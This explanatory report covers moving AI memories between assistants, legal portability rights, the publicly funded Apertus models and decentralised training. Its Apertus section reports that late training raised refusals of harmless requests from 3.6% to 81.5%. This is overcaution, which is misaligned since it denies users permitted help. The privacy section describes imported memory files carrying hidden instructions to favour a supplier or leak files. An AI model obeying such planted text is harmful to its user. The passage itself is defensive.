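She leaves when 60 × (1 − t) is less than 24, where t is the share transferred, so the threshold is 60%. An improvement from 10% to 50% would save her 24 units of work if she moved, but it wouldn't change her decision. The threshold also rises with time. If another year of use raised the work of rebuilding to 100 units, the threshold would be 76%.

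These shares measure the effort of rebuilding, not the number of files. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues point out that the most valuable memories are the few an assistant needs in every conversation. A one-page list of the caterer's rules and regular clients might be more useful than all 900 transcripts, so a crude tool could get her past the threshold. She could also keep the old account for a few months to look things up.

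### What the import tools move

By March 2026, users could import memories into Claude and Gemini by copying a prompt into their old assistant. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt for listing everything the old assistant has stored or learned about the user, including instructions, personal details, projects and corrections. The list should use the user's own words where possible and should not be a summary. The user pastes it into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries that the user can review.

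This works without any agreement between the companies, because both assistants can read ordinary text. But the user can't check whether the list is complete. The old assistant may leave out something it would have found by searching past chats, or state a wrong guess as a fact. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude, whose memory focuses on work, may not keep unrelated personal details, so the caterer's pricing rules would probably carry over but her daughter's name might be lost.

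Gemini also accepts whole conversations. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, a user can download an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it as a ZIP file of up to 5 gigabytes, up to five times a day. The user can then search and continue the old chats in Gemini. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models, so someone who leaves OpenAI this way helps Google improve its own AI.

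At launch, neither of Gemini's import methods was available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, or to business accounts and people under 18, according to *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026). Europeans have some of the strongest legal rights to take their data out of a service, but they could not initially use either method to move it into Gemini. TechRound attributes the gap to European data rules, but Google gave no reason in its announcement.

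Even a complete transcript can lack information a new assistant would need. If the caterer asks her assistant to compare marquee hire prices, it may search the web on its provider's servers. The transcript will contain the answer and some links, but usually not the passages the model read. If she then asks a new assistant to recheck one price, it has to search again, and the page may have changed.

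Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) describes the same problem for developers who build on AI companies' programming interfaces. Some providers return a model's reasoning only as encrypted text, or replace part of the conversation with a reference number for a record on their own servers. Earendil, which makes tools for AI agents, accepts that encryption can help privacy, since a provider can give the customer the encrypted text instead of storing it, but neither the customer nor a rival's model can read that text. As a practical test, Earendil proposes that a user should be able to export a session, cancel the old account and have another model continue the work.

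### Proposals for a common format

Moure and colleagues would build memory transfer on MCP. Any program can act as an MCP server, so an assistant could answer requests for its user's memories as well as send requests to other services. A standard "memory server profile" would define which records an assistant can request, which permissions it needs and how the user gives consent. The caterer might let a new assistant read her menus and prices but not her conversations about staff. The new assistant would request the menus and prices, and the old one would check her permission before sending them.

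A user's memories could stay with each assistant, or she could choose a separate "hub" that every assistant reads from and writes to. With a hub, she could change assistants without moving her memories. But whoever ran the hub would hold the combined record from all her assistants, and could become a new point of control. She would be safer if she could move the hub to another operator and keep its address, as the owner of an email domain can when changing email providers.

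Moure and colleagues consider incentives a bigger obstacle than engineering, since companies gain from keeping users' context. If voluntary standards fail, they suggest that competition authorities treat it as illegal tying when a company forces users of its assistant to use its memory store too. They cite banking as a precedent. EU law makes banks give licensed companies free access to customers' account data, while American banks mostly adopted a voluntary standard that now covers 114 million customer connections. But a bank payment has an amount, a date and a recipient, and it is less obvious how an assistant's memory should record that somebody tends to underprice large events.

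Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues at MacPaw, a Ukrainian software company, propose the most detailed format, a folder of text files that anyone can open without an account. If a receiving program doesn't recognise a type of record, it must keep the record unchanged so that the next program can still use it. Each program rebuilds its own search index from the original text.

It also records deletions. Suppose the caterer deletes a note about a client's illness in March and restores a February backup in April. The receiving program applies its list of deletions before it adds anything, so the note doesn't come back. The deletion record also lists the summaries and index entries that the program removed with the note. This helps prevent people from restoring deleted data by accident, but no file can prove that a company hasn't kept another copy.

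MacPaw has written and published two implementations, which produce identical output on 26 test cases. Only one product uses the format. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues admit that adoption is unproven and governance isn't yet neutral, and they promise to move the project to an independent body once others have adopted it.

Several formats are competing. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues mention one called Portable Agent Memory and a draft submitted to the IETF. The web-standards body W3C hosts a group with the same purpose, which issued the *Call for Participation in AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* (2026) in June. The group doesn't control the protocol it works on, which W3C says is defined in a separate draft that no IETF working group has adopted. None of these formats will help most users until the large assistants support one.

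### What the December letter leaves out

On 7 December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the document company Notion published a joint letter, Interoperable Context (2026), promising to support standards that let customers share information across AI tools. The letter first describes context broadly, including people's habits and preferences, the sources they trust and "what a good email looks like". Its examples of what should move are narrower: shared knowledge bases, instructions, skills, plug-ins and documents.

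The companies then write that users and platforms may reasonably expect conversation histories, memories and personalisation to stay "private within an agent or host platform". For most people, this is where an assistant records their habits and preferences. Under this plan, the caterer could take her price lists and her routine for writing quotes, but not necessarily her 900 conversations or anything the assistant had inferred from them.

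The exemption doesn't stop companies from exporting memories, and OpenAI already lets users download their chats. Privacy is a good reason to limit what connected agents can read, but a weak reason to refuse a transfer the user has requested. The letter treats users' and platforms' expectations alike, although they can conflict when a user wants to leave.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Notion form AI data interoperability consortium* that the consortium plans common file formats. Anthropic isn't a member, though it developed MCP and the skills format that OpenAI and Microsoft's plug-in standard builds on.

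Steph Ango of Obsidian, a note-taking app that keeps notes as ordinary files, quickly organised a reply, also titled Interoperable Context (2026). It argues that connecting two services through a company's interface is only "permissioned access", because the company can change its terms. The signatories want people to keep their work in open file formats that any program can read offline.

Manton Reece, a software developer, likes the idea but thinks it neglects people who work mostly on phones. *Interoperable Context* (Reece, 2026) argues that they need online storage and open interfaces, and that the real problem is interfaces that require a company's approval. For AI memory, files would meet much of the need. The caterer could keep her rules and facts in a text file and give it to any assistant. The file wouldn't capture what the assistant infers later unless the assistant also wrote to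 it.

### What European law requires

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. They may pass the data to another company or ask for a direct transfer where technically feasible. The right applies when a company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract.

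In 2017 guidance, Europe's data-protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include data that a service observes, such as a person's search history, but not data that the company infers. The caterer's chats are therefore covered, but an assistant's conclusion that she underprices large events probably isn't. AI memory mixes both kinds of data, and Moure and colleagues want regulators to confirm that portability rights cover it.

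The gap matters less for assistants than for most other services, because a rival that receives the caterer's transcripts can draw its own conclusions from them, possibly better ones. The caterer can also use Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, to ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, including inferences. The company normally has a month to answer, and the copy doesn't have to be in a format that another assistant can import.

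Direct transfer remains rare, according to *A turning point for AI portability*, published by the Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that helps companies build transfer tools. Companies mostly offer a download and leave users to move the data themselves. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, argue that European portability law still serves companies more than individuals, because it moves data from one company's store to another's. They propose letting people gather their data in a secure space of their own, where AI services could work on it.

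Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act is stronger than the GDPR right. It requires gatekeepers to provide free tools for portability and continuous, real-time access to data that a user provides or generates by using the service. The user can authorise another company to collect this data. The provider of an assistant covered by this rule would have to give a rival ongoing updates rather than a one-time download. Moure and colleagues say that the Act includes provisions for inferred data, but Article 6(9) doesn't mention inferences, so a gatekeeper could dispute whether it had to share them.

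The article applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. The Act lists virtual assistants as a category, but the Gemini app wasn't among the eight Google services designated in 2023. According to DTI, the Open Markets Institute and others were still asking the Commission to designate assistants and chatbots in early 2026. The duty therefore didn't apply to any stand-alone chatbot at that point. It could more easily apply to an AI feature inside Google Search, because Search is already a designated service.

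### Whether AI agents can do without permission

Law might matter less if an AI agent could move the data itself. Marro and Torr (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents make interoperability cheap and practically unavoidable. An agent can translate between two data formats without a programmer writing the conversion. If a company offers no programming interface, the agent can click through its website as a person would.

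As evidence, they cite WebArena, which tests agents on realistic websites. The best agents completed 8.87% of its tasks in March 2023 and 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. Agents have kept improving since, so a lack of skill is unlikely to be the main obstacle for long.

The memory imports described above partly confirm the claim. Anthropic didn't need OpenAI's file format or cooperation to import memories from ChatGPT, because it wrote one prompt and two language models did the translation.

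But this method works only if the old company allows it. OpenAI runs the assistant that answers the prompt, and could train it to refuse. An agent can copy only what the website shows, so it can't retrieve encrypted reasoning or an inferred profile that the company never displays. Marro and Torr acknowledge that many terms of service ban automated access and that website operators have begun to counter it. Cloudflare, for instance, leads suspected AI crawlers through pages of nonsense to waste their resources.

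Amazon sued Perplexity over the same issue in November 2025, because Perplexity's AI browser could shop on Amazon for its users. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's rights, while Amazon argued that the agent also needed Amazon's permission. A small developer might give up rather than pay for such a case, even if it would have won.

So agents have removed much of the engineering work, but the incumbent can still object. Marro and Torr also warn that lock-in could move from the websites to the agents, whose owners might favour services that pay them. They recommend open-source agents as the best defence. Someone who used a closed agent to escape one company's control would have to trust that agent with the passwords to their other accounts.

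### Privacy and security

A complete export contains detailed personal information about its owner. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) points out that a readable chat archive on a phone could endanger someone at a military checkpoint. An export can also contain information about other people. The caterer's conversations include clients' allergies and an employee's divorce, and none of those people agreed to a transfer.

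The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, built Selective Memory, a tool that reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude archive on the user's computer and looks for words and patterns that suggest sensitive subjects such as health, money or location. The user chooses which conversations to keep and what to black out, then saves the edited file for the new assistant. CDT presents the tool as a demonstration for AI companies to follow.

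Users still have to install the Python programming language and review conversations one by one. In the earlier calculation, the caterer gained only 6 units by moving when 70% of her context transferred. If the effort of reviewing her conversations came to 8 units, she would stay. Every conversation she removed would also lower the share that transferred. An assistant's own export page could do this sorting with much less work for the user.

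Tech and Social Cohesion adds that the tool's categories cover only some dangers. In some places, revealing a person's religion or attendance at a protest can be more dangerous than revealing their bank balance. Because the code is open, local groups could add their own rules.

Imports carry a different risk because assistants read saved memories as part of their input, often in every conversation. If a stranger offered the caterer a set of "memories for caterers", it could contain a hidden instruction to recommend one supplier or to send her files elsewhere. This resembles tool poisoning in MCP, but a planted memory could keep influencing the assistant for months. An assistant should therefore treat imported text as information to check with the user, not as instructions.

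These objections are better reasons for adding safeguards than for keeping people with their current assistant. The company a user is leaving already holds the same sensitive record, and it may also change its policies or have a data breach. DTI is testing a registry that checks whether companies receiving transfers store data securely and get meaningful consent. It would help users who can't judge a new company themselves, provided that the large companies paying for such schemes couldn't use it to keep out competitors.

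### Whether export helps if few people leave

Europeans have had the GDPR's portability right since 2018, but most have never used it. In the DTI article, the writer, who had predicted that companies would supply more export tools than people wanted, now thinks AI is changing this. As signs of demand, the article mentions a hackathon for portability tools and people who switched assistants after news events because of a company's values. It gives no figures for how many people moved their data.

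A provider may not worry much if a small number of subscribers leave. Suppose a company has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and it raises the price to $21. It loses revenue only if more than about 4.8% of them leave. If export tools increase departures from 1% to 3%, thousands of people benefit, but the price rise still increases revenue.

People who stay with an assistant can also benefit from other people's freedom to choose. New users have no context to lose, so a company that charges everyone the same price has to keep that price attractive to them, which also protects the caterer. If the company can charge established users more than newcomers, she loses that protection and portability becomes much more important to her.

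Import tools can also spread without a law, because a challenger benefits from every user it attracts. The company with the most users has the least reason to make leaving easy. This may explain why companies promote their import pages and say little about export. A legal duty is therefore most useful for export, where competition gives companies the least incentive to act.

### How the AT Protocol separates identity, data and application

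The AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky developed, shows what a more thorough design looks like. On most social networks, one company controls a person's account, stores the posts and runs the app. The AT Protocol divides these jobs:

- Identity: each account has a permanent identifier. A public directory shows which server holds the account's data and which cryptographic keys can sign for it. The readable username is a domain name, which the user can change without losing the account.
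- Data: posts, likes and follows are signed records in a repository on a personal data server. The user can choose the server or run one.
- Application: an app collects records from many servers and decides how to display, rank and moderate them. Several apps can use the same records.

Reece's blog uses an AT Protocol address to link to the Bluesky copy of his post about the December letters. The address contains his permanent identifier, the type of record and a key for that post, but not the name of the server that stores it. If he moved to another server, the same address would still lead to the post, and he would keep his followers because they follow the identifier. By contrast, a Gmail user who changes providers loses their email address.

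A user who has a backup and a personal recovery key can leave a server even if its operator refuses to cooperate. The user copies the repository from the backup to a new server and uses the key to sign a change to the directory entry. Most people have never set up a recovery key, so they depend on the old server to authorise the move.

The same division would suit AI memory. The caterer would own the identifier, pay a host of her choice to store her memories and let whichever assistant she liked read them. But AT Protocol repositories are public by design, so anyone adapting them for private conversations would have to add encryption and precise permissions.

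Bluesky is more centralized in practice than its design requires. By late 2025 it had about 40 million registered accounts, almost all of them on servers run by the company, because most people accepted the default. The company also ran the main directory of identities, which other servers and apps rely on, though it announced a plan that year to hand the directory to an independent Swiss association.

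The separation has nevertheless protected some users. In August 2025 Bluesky blocked its app in Mississippi because it objected to the state's age-verification law, but people there could still reach their accounts and posts through other apps. Blacksky, a community started by Black users, runs its own data servers and has built replacements for much of Bluesky's other infrastructure. Its members can set their own moderation rules and still talk to everyone on Bluesky, which they could not have done by exporting their posts from an ordinary social network.

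## Publicly funded models: Apertus and proposals for joint public provision

Someone who can take all their memories to another assistant still has to choose among models that a few companies designed. Apertus, a family of language models first released on 2 September 2025, adds an option that no company owns. Two Swiss public universities trained the models on a public supercomputer, and anyone may use, copy or change them.

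A government can spend public money on AI by training a model, running models that others have trained, or buying access from companies. These options cost very different amounts and give the public different kinds of control.

### Who built Apertus and who paid

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich lead the project, according to CSCS (2026). Taxpayers fund all three institutions. The ETH Board, which oversees them, has also given the wider Swiss AI Initiative about CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028. Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecom company, is a strategic partner.

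The Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they used up to 4,096 of these chips to train the first version of the model from scratch, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, trains the first models further so that they can also understand images and speech. The team had to share Alps with other scientists. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that for about two weeks Apertus trained only at night and at weekends because another project needed the whole machine.

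The project received 9 million chip-hours for version 1.5, but the main training runs used only about 2 million. Much of the rest went on experiments, tests and later stages of training. The main runs would have cost about $5 million and the whole allocation $22.5 million at the earlier invented rental rate of $2.50 per chip-hour. A government that budgeted only for the main runs would run out of money long before it had a usable model.

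### Training data and opt-outs

The developers trained the first version of Apertus on 15 trillion tokens of public text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it non-English. They also tried to respect website owners' objections to the use of their text, including late objections.

Websites use a file called robots.txt to list the programs that should stay away. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked this file for up to two million of the largest websites in January 2025. They then took copies of the web going back to 2013 and deleted everything those sites now blocked AI crawlers from reading. If a newspaper had published articles in 2016 and blocked AI crawlers in 2024, this method would remove the 2016 articles, whereas most AI developers train on old copies of the web that would still contain them. The deletions removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text. If a site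 had no robots.txt file or had gone offline, they treated its text as free to use.

The Apertus developers also replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and similar details with markers. They left a small share of the tokens out of the training target so that the model would be less able to recite long passages word for word.

The Apertus team published the models' weights, training code and intermediate versions, and the scripts for rebuilding the data. It also published a charter of the principles the models should follow. Someone who disagrees with a principle can retrain the model but can't vote on the charter.

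### How Apertus scores

The table gives percentage scores from Xu and colleagues, with every model's step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. OLMo is another fully open model, and Qwen3.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70 billion parameters) | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion) | OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) | Qwen3.5 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 89.5 |
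| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 89.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 83.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.3 |

Apertus 1.5 is a large improvement, but Qwen3.5 does better in every row of the table with less than half the parameters, even on questions about Switzerland. Apertus's stricter rules about data may explain part of the gap. Openness alone can't explain it, because OLMo's developers also publish their data and OLMo does much better than Apertus at mathematics and programming.

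Apertus does best where companies have little reason to compete. In a blind test of translation from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, raters gave the smaller Apertus 1.5 model 77.1 points out of 100. EuroLLM, a larger European model, scored 3.5, and a model of the same size from Mistral scored 0. The raters came from the Apertus team and its professional contacts, but bias is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Apertus also beat both models in the dialects of Bern and St. Gallen, but scored only about 30.

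The last stages of training made the Apertus models too cautious. On a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, though some of those requests arguably deserve a refusal. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus, though fully open, reproduces biases found in large commercial systems.

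### Who uses it

*One year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads of Apertus by September 2026. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred adapted versions.

The canton of Ticino uses an adapted version of the smaller model to translate official documents. Its migration office handles personal papers in several languages and doesn't want to send them to a company abroad. A newsroom in Basel uses Apertus to search years of parliamentary transcripts. AI Singapore built one version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Apertus because it wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the underlying model.

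Other users are less satisfied. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions about the city and hasn't used it for clients, mainly because too much of its output is unsupported by the documents it is given. An engineer at Artificialy, the company that built Ticino's translation service, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Ibrahim reports that the Apertus team plans version 2.0 for 2027.

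Apertus also gets little user feedback, which commercial developers have plenty of. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton agreed to pass on voluntary feedback from users of its assistant, Lumo, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

### A utility for running public models

Supercomputing centres are good at long research jobs, but few are set up to answer millions of short questions day and night. The non-profit project Public AI therefore runs the Public AI Inference Utility, which opened alongside Apertus in September 2025. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers.

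Suppose a teacher opens the utility's website and asks for a reading exercise in Romansh. The website can add standing instructions for Swiss users to her request. A routing program then sends it to a group of chips with spare capacity, which may be in another country. Those chips run Apertus and send back the exercise. By default, nobody uses her text for training, according to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025).

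The teacher pays nothing. Governments and companies donate the chip time, and advertising covers some of the remaining cost. Public AI's team gets grants from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation, according to its *About us*. Any of these funders could withdraw their support. Public AI hopes that states will eventually provide stable funding, and it plans paid tiers for heavier users.

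The project was meant to show that public AI can work "outside the orbit of big tech", as Public AI's *Become an Inference Partner* puts it. But it started with help from Amazon's cloud division and Intel, according to Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026).

Apertus doesn't depend on the utility, because anyone may host it. Xu and colleagues timed the larger model at five other providers, and the slowest took about twice as long to answer as the fastest. When compressed, the larger model fits on a single chip with 96 GB of memory, so a canton or a hospital could run it in its own building.

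Some public institutions host models made by companies. *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026) describes a US national laboratory that runs dozens of open models on its supercomputers, including ones from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Only scientists connected to the government's laboratories and its Genesis Mission research programme can use the service.

### Why open models might need public institutions

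*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for services like these. Joshua Tan belongs to Metagov, which sponsors the utility, so he has a stake in what the paper advocates.

Tan and colleagues start from the premise that open weights are of little use until somebody supplies chips, adapts the model to a task, connects it to tools and keeps the service running. They compare this to a library where the books are free, but there are so many that only people who can pay a private guide can find one to read.

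Open models are also harder to improve using feedback from users. If a hundred organisations host the same open model separately, each sees only a fraction of the users' questions and corrections, and the developer may see none.

They therefore want public money to cover hosting and later training as well as the first training run. Institutions that answer to the public would maintain the models, everyone could use and adapt them, and companies would commit to openness and safety. Governments already do some of this in different ways. Following *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025), Tan and colleagues distinguish contracts with private firms, networks of universities and non-profits, close state control of companies, and services provided directly by the state.

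### Five opposing views

Tan and colleagues answer five objections, with mixed success.

The first objection is that the market already gives people powerful AI cheaply or for free. They reply that access is not governance, because a company can withdraw a service whenever it likes. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 supports their point, though a government ordered it. But a public alternative protects people only if it is good enough to switch to, which makes one of their examples less persuasive now. Sweden trained its own model, GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT was poor at Nordic languages, whereas commercial open-weight models now outperform Apertus even on questions about Switzerland.

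Others say that open source will win if everyone is patient. Tan and colleagues answer with monthly downloads from Hugging Face in late May 2025:

| Model | Maker | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Meta, a company | 6 million |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit | 900,000 |
| OLMo 2-7B | The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | 29,000 |

Meta's model was downloaded about 200 times as often as OLMo. Open-weight models have since come to handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter, so the optimists were partly right about use. But companies still make the leading open-weight models, so the reply is still right about that.

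The third view is that commercial hosting of open models already works, so nobody needs new institutions. The reply is that hosts may disappear and licences may change, with Llama as the main example. This reply is the least convincing of the five, because many newer models have looser licences than Llama's, and if one host closes, its customers can go to another. Public hosting is more useful for people who can't pay, and for models with too few users to interest a company.

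Regulation might also be a better tool than public spending. Tan and colleagues agree that regulation is essential, but argue that it restrains companies without giving anyone the ability to build. This slightly understates what regulation can do, because the European Commission's orders on Android give rivals access they lacked. Still, no regulation would have produced a model that translates into Sursilvan. A state that trains models also gains people with the expertise its regulators need.

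The last objection is that public AI would be slow, wasteful and easy for political or commercial interests to capture. Tan and colleagues respond by pointing to GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These examples show that public projects can succeed, but not how often they do, and Hubble was launched with a faulty mirror. Tan and colleagues also cite CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, as proof that institutions can resist capture. Whether a new institution would resist it depends on its rules, which they hardly discuss.

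### Who would decide

Two proposals for joint provision are named after older European projects. Tan and colleagues describe "Airbus for AI" as a partnership of many national bodies, each run as a public utility. "CERN for AI" would be a shared research organisation that states create by treaty. Each name covers several plans, so the table assumes rules like those of Airbus and CERN and adds the two main alternatives.

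| Form | Who appoints its leaders | Who can veto | Who pays | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | The government, often through a board | The government, and parliament through the budget | Taxpayers | Users, but taxpayers keep paying |
| Joint venture | The national partners | Any partner whose consent the contract requires | The partners, state lenders and customers | A partner, on the agreed terms |
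| Treaty body | A council of member states | Usually no single state, though a minority can block major decisions | Members, roughly by national income | A member state, after giving notice |
| Cooperative | The members, with one vote each | A majority of members | Members, through fees and capital | Any member |

A state agency can act fastest, because only one government has to agree. That government can also change its mind, cut the budget or interfere. Apertus is close to a state agency in form, but universities run it, which gives researchers some independence from ministers.

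A joint venture is harder for one government to stop. Britain withdrew from the Airbus project in 1969, but France and West Germany carried on, and a British company bought a 20% share ten years later. But partners usually want contracts and jobs in proportion to what they pay, which can spread the work over too many places. They also have to sell something, so a joint venture for AI would probably serve paying customers first.

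Each CERN member state has one vote in the council, however much it pays. Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983, and the laboratory kept running throughout. A treaty can also protect an organisation's buildings and records from its host country. No other form in the table has that protection, which would matter if a host government tried to switch a model off. Setting up a treaty organisation is slow, though, because states have to negotiate and ratify the treaty first. CERN publishes physics, which few governments have a reason to keep secret, whereas members of an AI body would soon disagree about who may use a model that finds software flaws.

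In all three forms, users have influence only through their governments. A user in Nairobi would have none unless Kenya joined. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research non-profit, explores ways to give people a direct say, including cooperatives, data trusts and other kinds of shared ownership. In 2023 it worked with Anthropic to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Anthropic then used those principles to train an experimental version of Claude. The participants influenced that version but had no power over the company's products, whereas members of a cooperative could dismiss managers who ignored them.

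Commons ownership would go further by having a trust hold the model and its name for a stated purpose, so that even a majority of members couldn't sell them. Contributors might choose some of the trustees, much as Wikipedia's volunteers help choose the board of the foundation that runs its servers.

Money is the difficulty for both. A million members could pay for all the computing behind Apertus 1.5 by contributing $22.50 each. Each would have to pay $50,000 a year to match the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. A cooperative that raised such sums from investors would struggle to keep its members in control.

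### What public budgets can buy

The largest public programmes are also small beside OpenAI.

| Spending | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | About $50 billion | $50 billion |
| EU supercomputers and AI factories, 2021–2027 | About €10 billion | €1.4 billion |
| US research resource, as proposed in January 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | $0.43 billion |

OpenAI spends roughly thirty times the European figure and 115 times the American one. At that rate, it would spend the value of Apertus 1.5's computing allocation in about four hours.

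By October 2025, the EU had chosen 19 AI factories, centres that give companies and researchers supercomputer time and technical help. It also plans up to five much larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in 2025 it hoped to raise €20 billion for them from public and private investors. Five gigafactories would have about half a million chips in total. OpenAI was already using more than three times that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though the gigafactories' chips would be newer and faster than H100s.

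The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in 2024 as a pilot much smaller than proposed. The government relied on 26 corporate and non-profit partners, according to Lawfare. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, contribute access to their closed models. American academics therefore get some of their capacity for independent research from companies they may want to study.

Public budgets of this size won't produce a model that competes with GPT-6. One 2024 plan for a "CERN for AI" put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, less than OpenAI now spends on compute in a single year.

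But running models is much cheaper than developing them at the frontier. If each of Switzerland's nine million residents sent five requests a day, of 2,000 tokens each, they would use 90 billion tokens a day. At $0.14 per million tokens, the average price on OpenRouter in late November 2026, that would cost $12,600 a day, or $4.6 million a year. That average reflects cheap models and a lot of reused input, so a national service might pay ten times as much, or $46 million a year, which is about $5 per resident.

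A modest budget can therefore pay for a free basic assistant for a whole country, models in neglected languages, and systems that handle confidential documents inside a government's own offices. It can also pay for models whose internals independent researchers can examine.

### Politics, suppliers and the number of users

Under public ownership, the risk is capture by politicians rather than shareholders. After a 2016 law let Poland's treasury minister appoint the heads of public television, it became a mouthpiece for the governing party. A government could do the same to a public assistant by rewriting the instructions the assistant gets with every request, and most users would never see the change. Publishing those instructions would help, and so would a board whose members the government can't dismiss at will. Because Apertus's weights are public, a canton that distrusted a new version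 could also keep using the old one.

Dependence on suppliers is harder to avoid. Alps runs on Nvidia chips, and the US government can restrict their export. In January 2025 it announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries, including Switzerland, could buy, but it dropped the rule in May before companies had to comply. Another public model on the same chips would not have reduced that risk. If exports were restricted, chips already installed would keep working, so a country with its own computer would have more time to respond than one that rents from an American cloud.

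Apertus also depends on a commercial open-weight model. To train the smaller version to follow the charter, the team needed a model to criticise its answers. Xu and colleagues found that Apertus followed the charter better when it criticised itself but became worse at mathematics, so they used Alibaba's Qwen instead. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, the team could keep using its copy of Qwen but would have to look elsewhere for a better model.

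Inefficiency is hard to judge from one project. The Apertus team built a useful model with a tiny fraction of a frontier budget, but the non-profit behind OLMo got better results in several areas with an even smaller budget. Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about how much of Switzerland's public computing Apertus should receive, since other scientists need the same machine.

Having few users matters most if a public model is meant as a fallback for people cut off by a company or a foreign government. Few would choose a model about two years behind the frontier when the best open-weight models are only a few months behind. To provide a fallback, a government would get more for its money by hosting those models on chips it owns than by training its own general-purpose model. It would still depend on Moonshot or DeepSeek for the next version, so it should also keep a team that can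 train models, like the one in Lausanne and Zurich. That team could spend most of its time on Romansh, medical records and other work that companies neglect.

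## Decentralised training: building a model on computers with many owners

The Swiss team could train Apertus because a public institution owned a supercomputer. Decentralised training replaces the supercomputer with chips that belong to many people and communicate over the internet. If this worked for the strongest models, people could build them without a giant data centre, and no single company or government could easily stop the work.

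By 2026, groups of strangers had trained models of up to 72 billion parameters this way. Those models are far less capable than frontier models, though, and each project still had one company running it.

### Why training usually happens in one building

A model learns in small steps. In each step, the chips training it process some text, calculate a slight change to every parameter, and combine their changes before starting the next step. This means they have to exchange data constantly, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Developers therefore put thousands of chips in one place and connect them with very fast cables. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* estimates that internet connections carry 100 to 1,000 times less data than the links inside a data centre.

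Suppose several sites train a model with 10 billion parameters, and each parameter takes 2 bytes. A full set of changes to the parameters is then 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites share changes after every step, the chips work for 10 seconds in every 170. If the sites share changes after every 500 steps, the chips work for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, which adds about 3% to the training time.

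Most homes have much slower connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, the same transfer would take 44 minutes, and training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with an exchange after every step would take about 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known way to communicate less often comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for hundreds of steps at a time:

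1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for, say, 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round and sends only that difference.
4. The sites average the differences, and a procedure called the outer optimiser uses the average to update the shared model.
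5. Every site takes the updated model and starts the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 0.50, and four sites end the round with 0.46, 0.48, 0.44 and 0.46. The average change is −0.04, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.46. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds may end up a little below 0.46.

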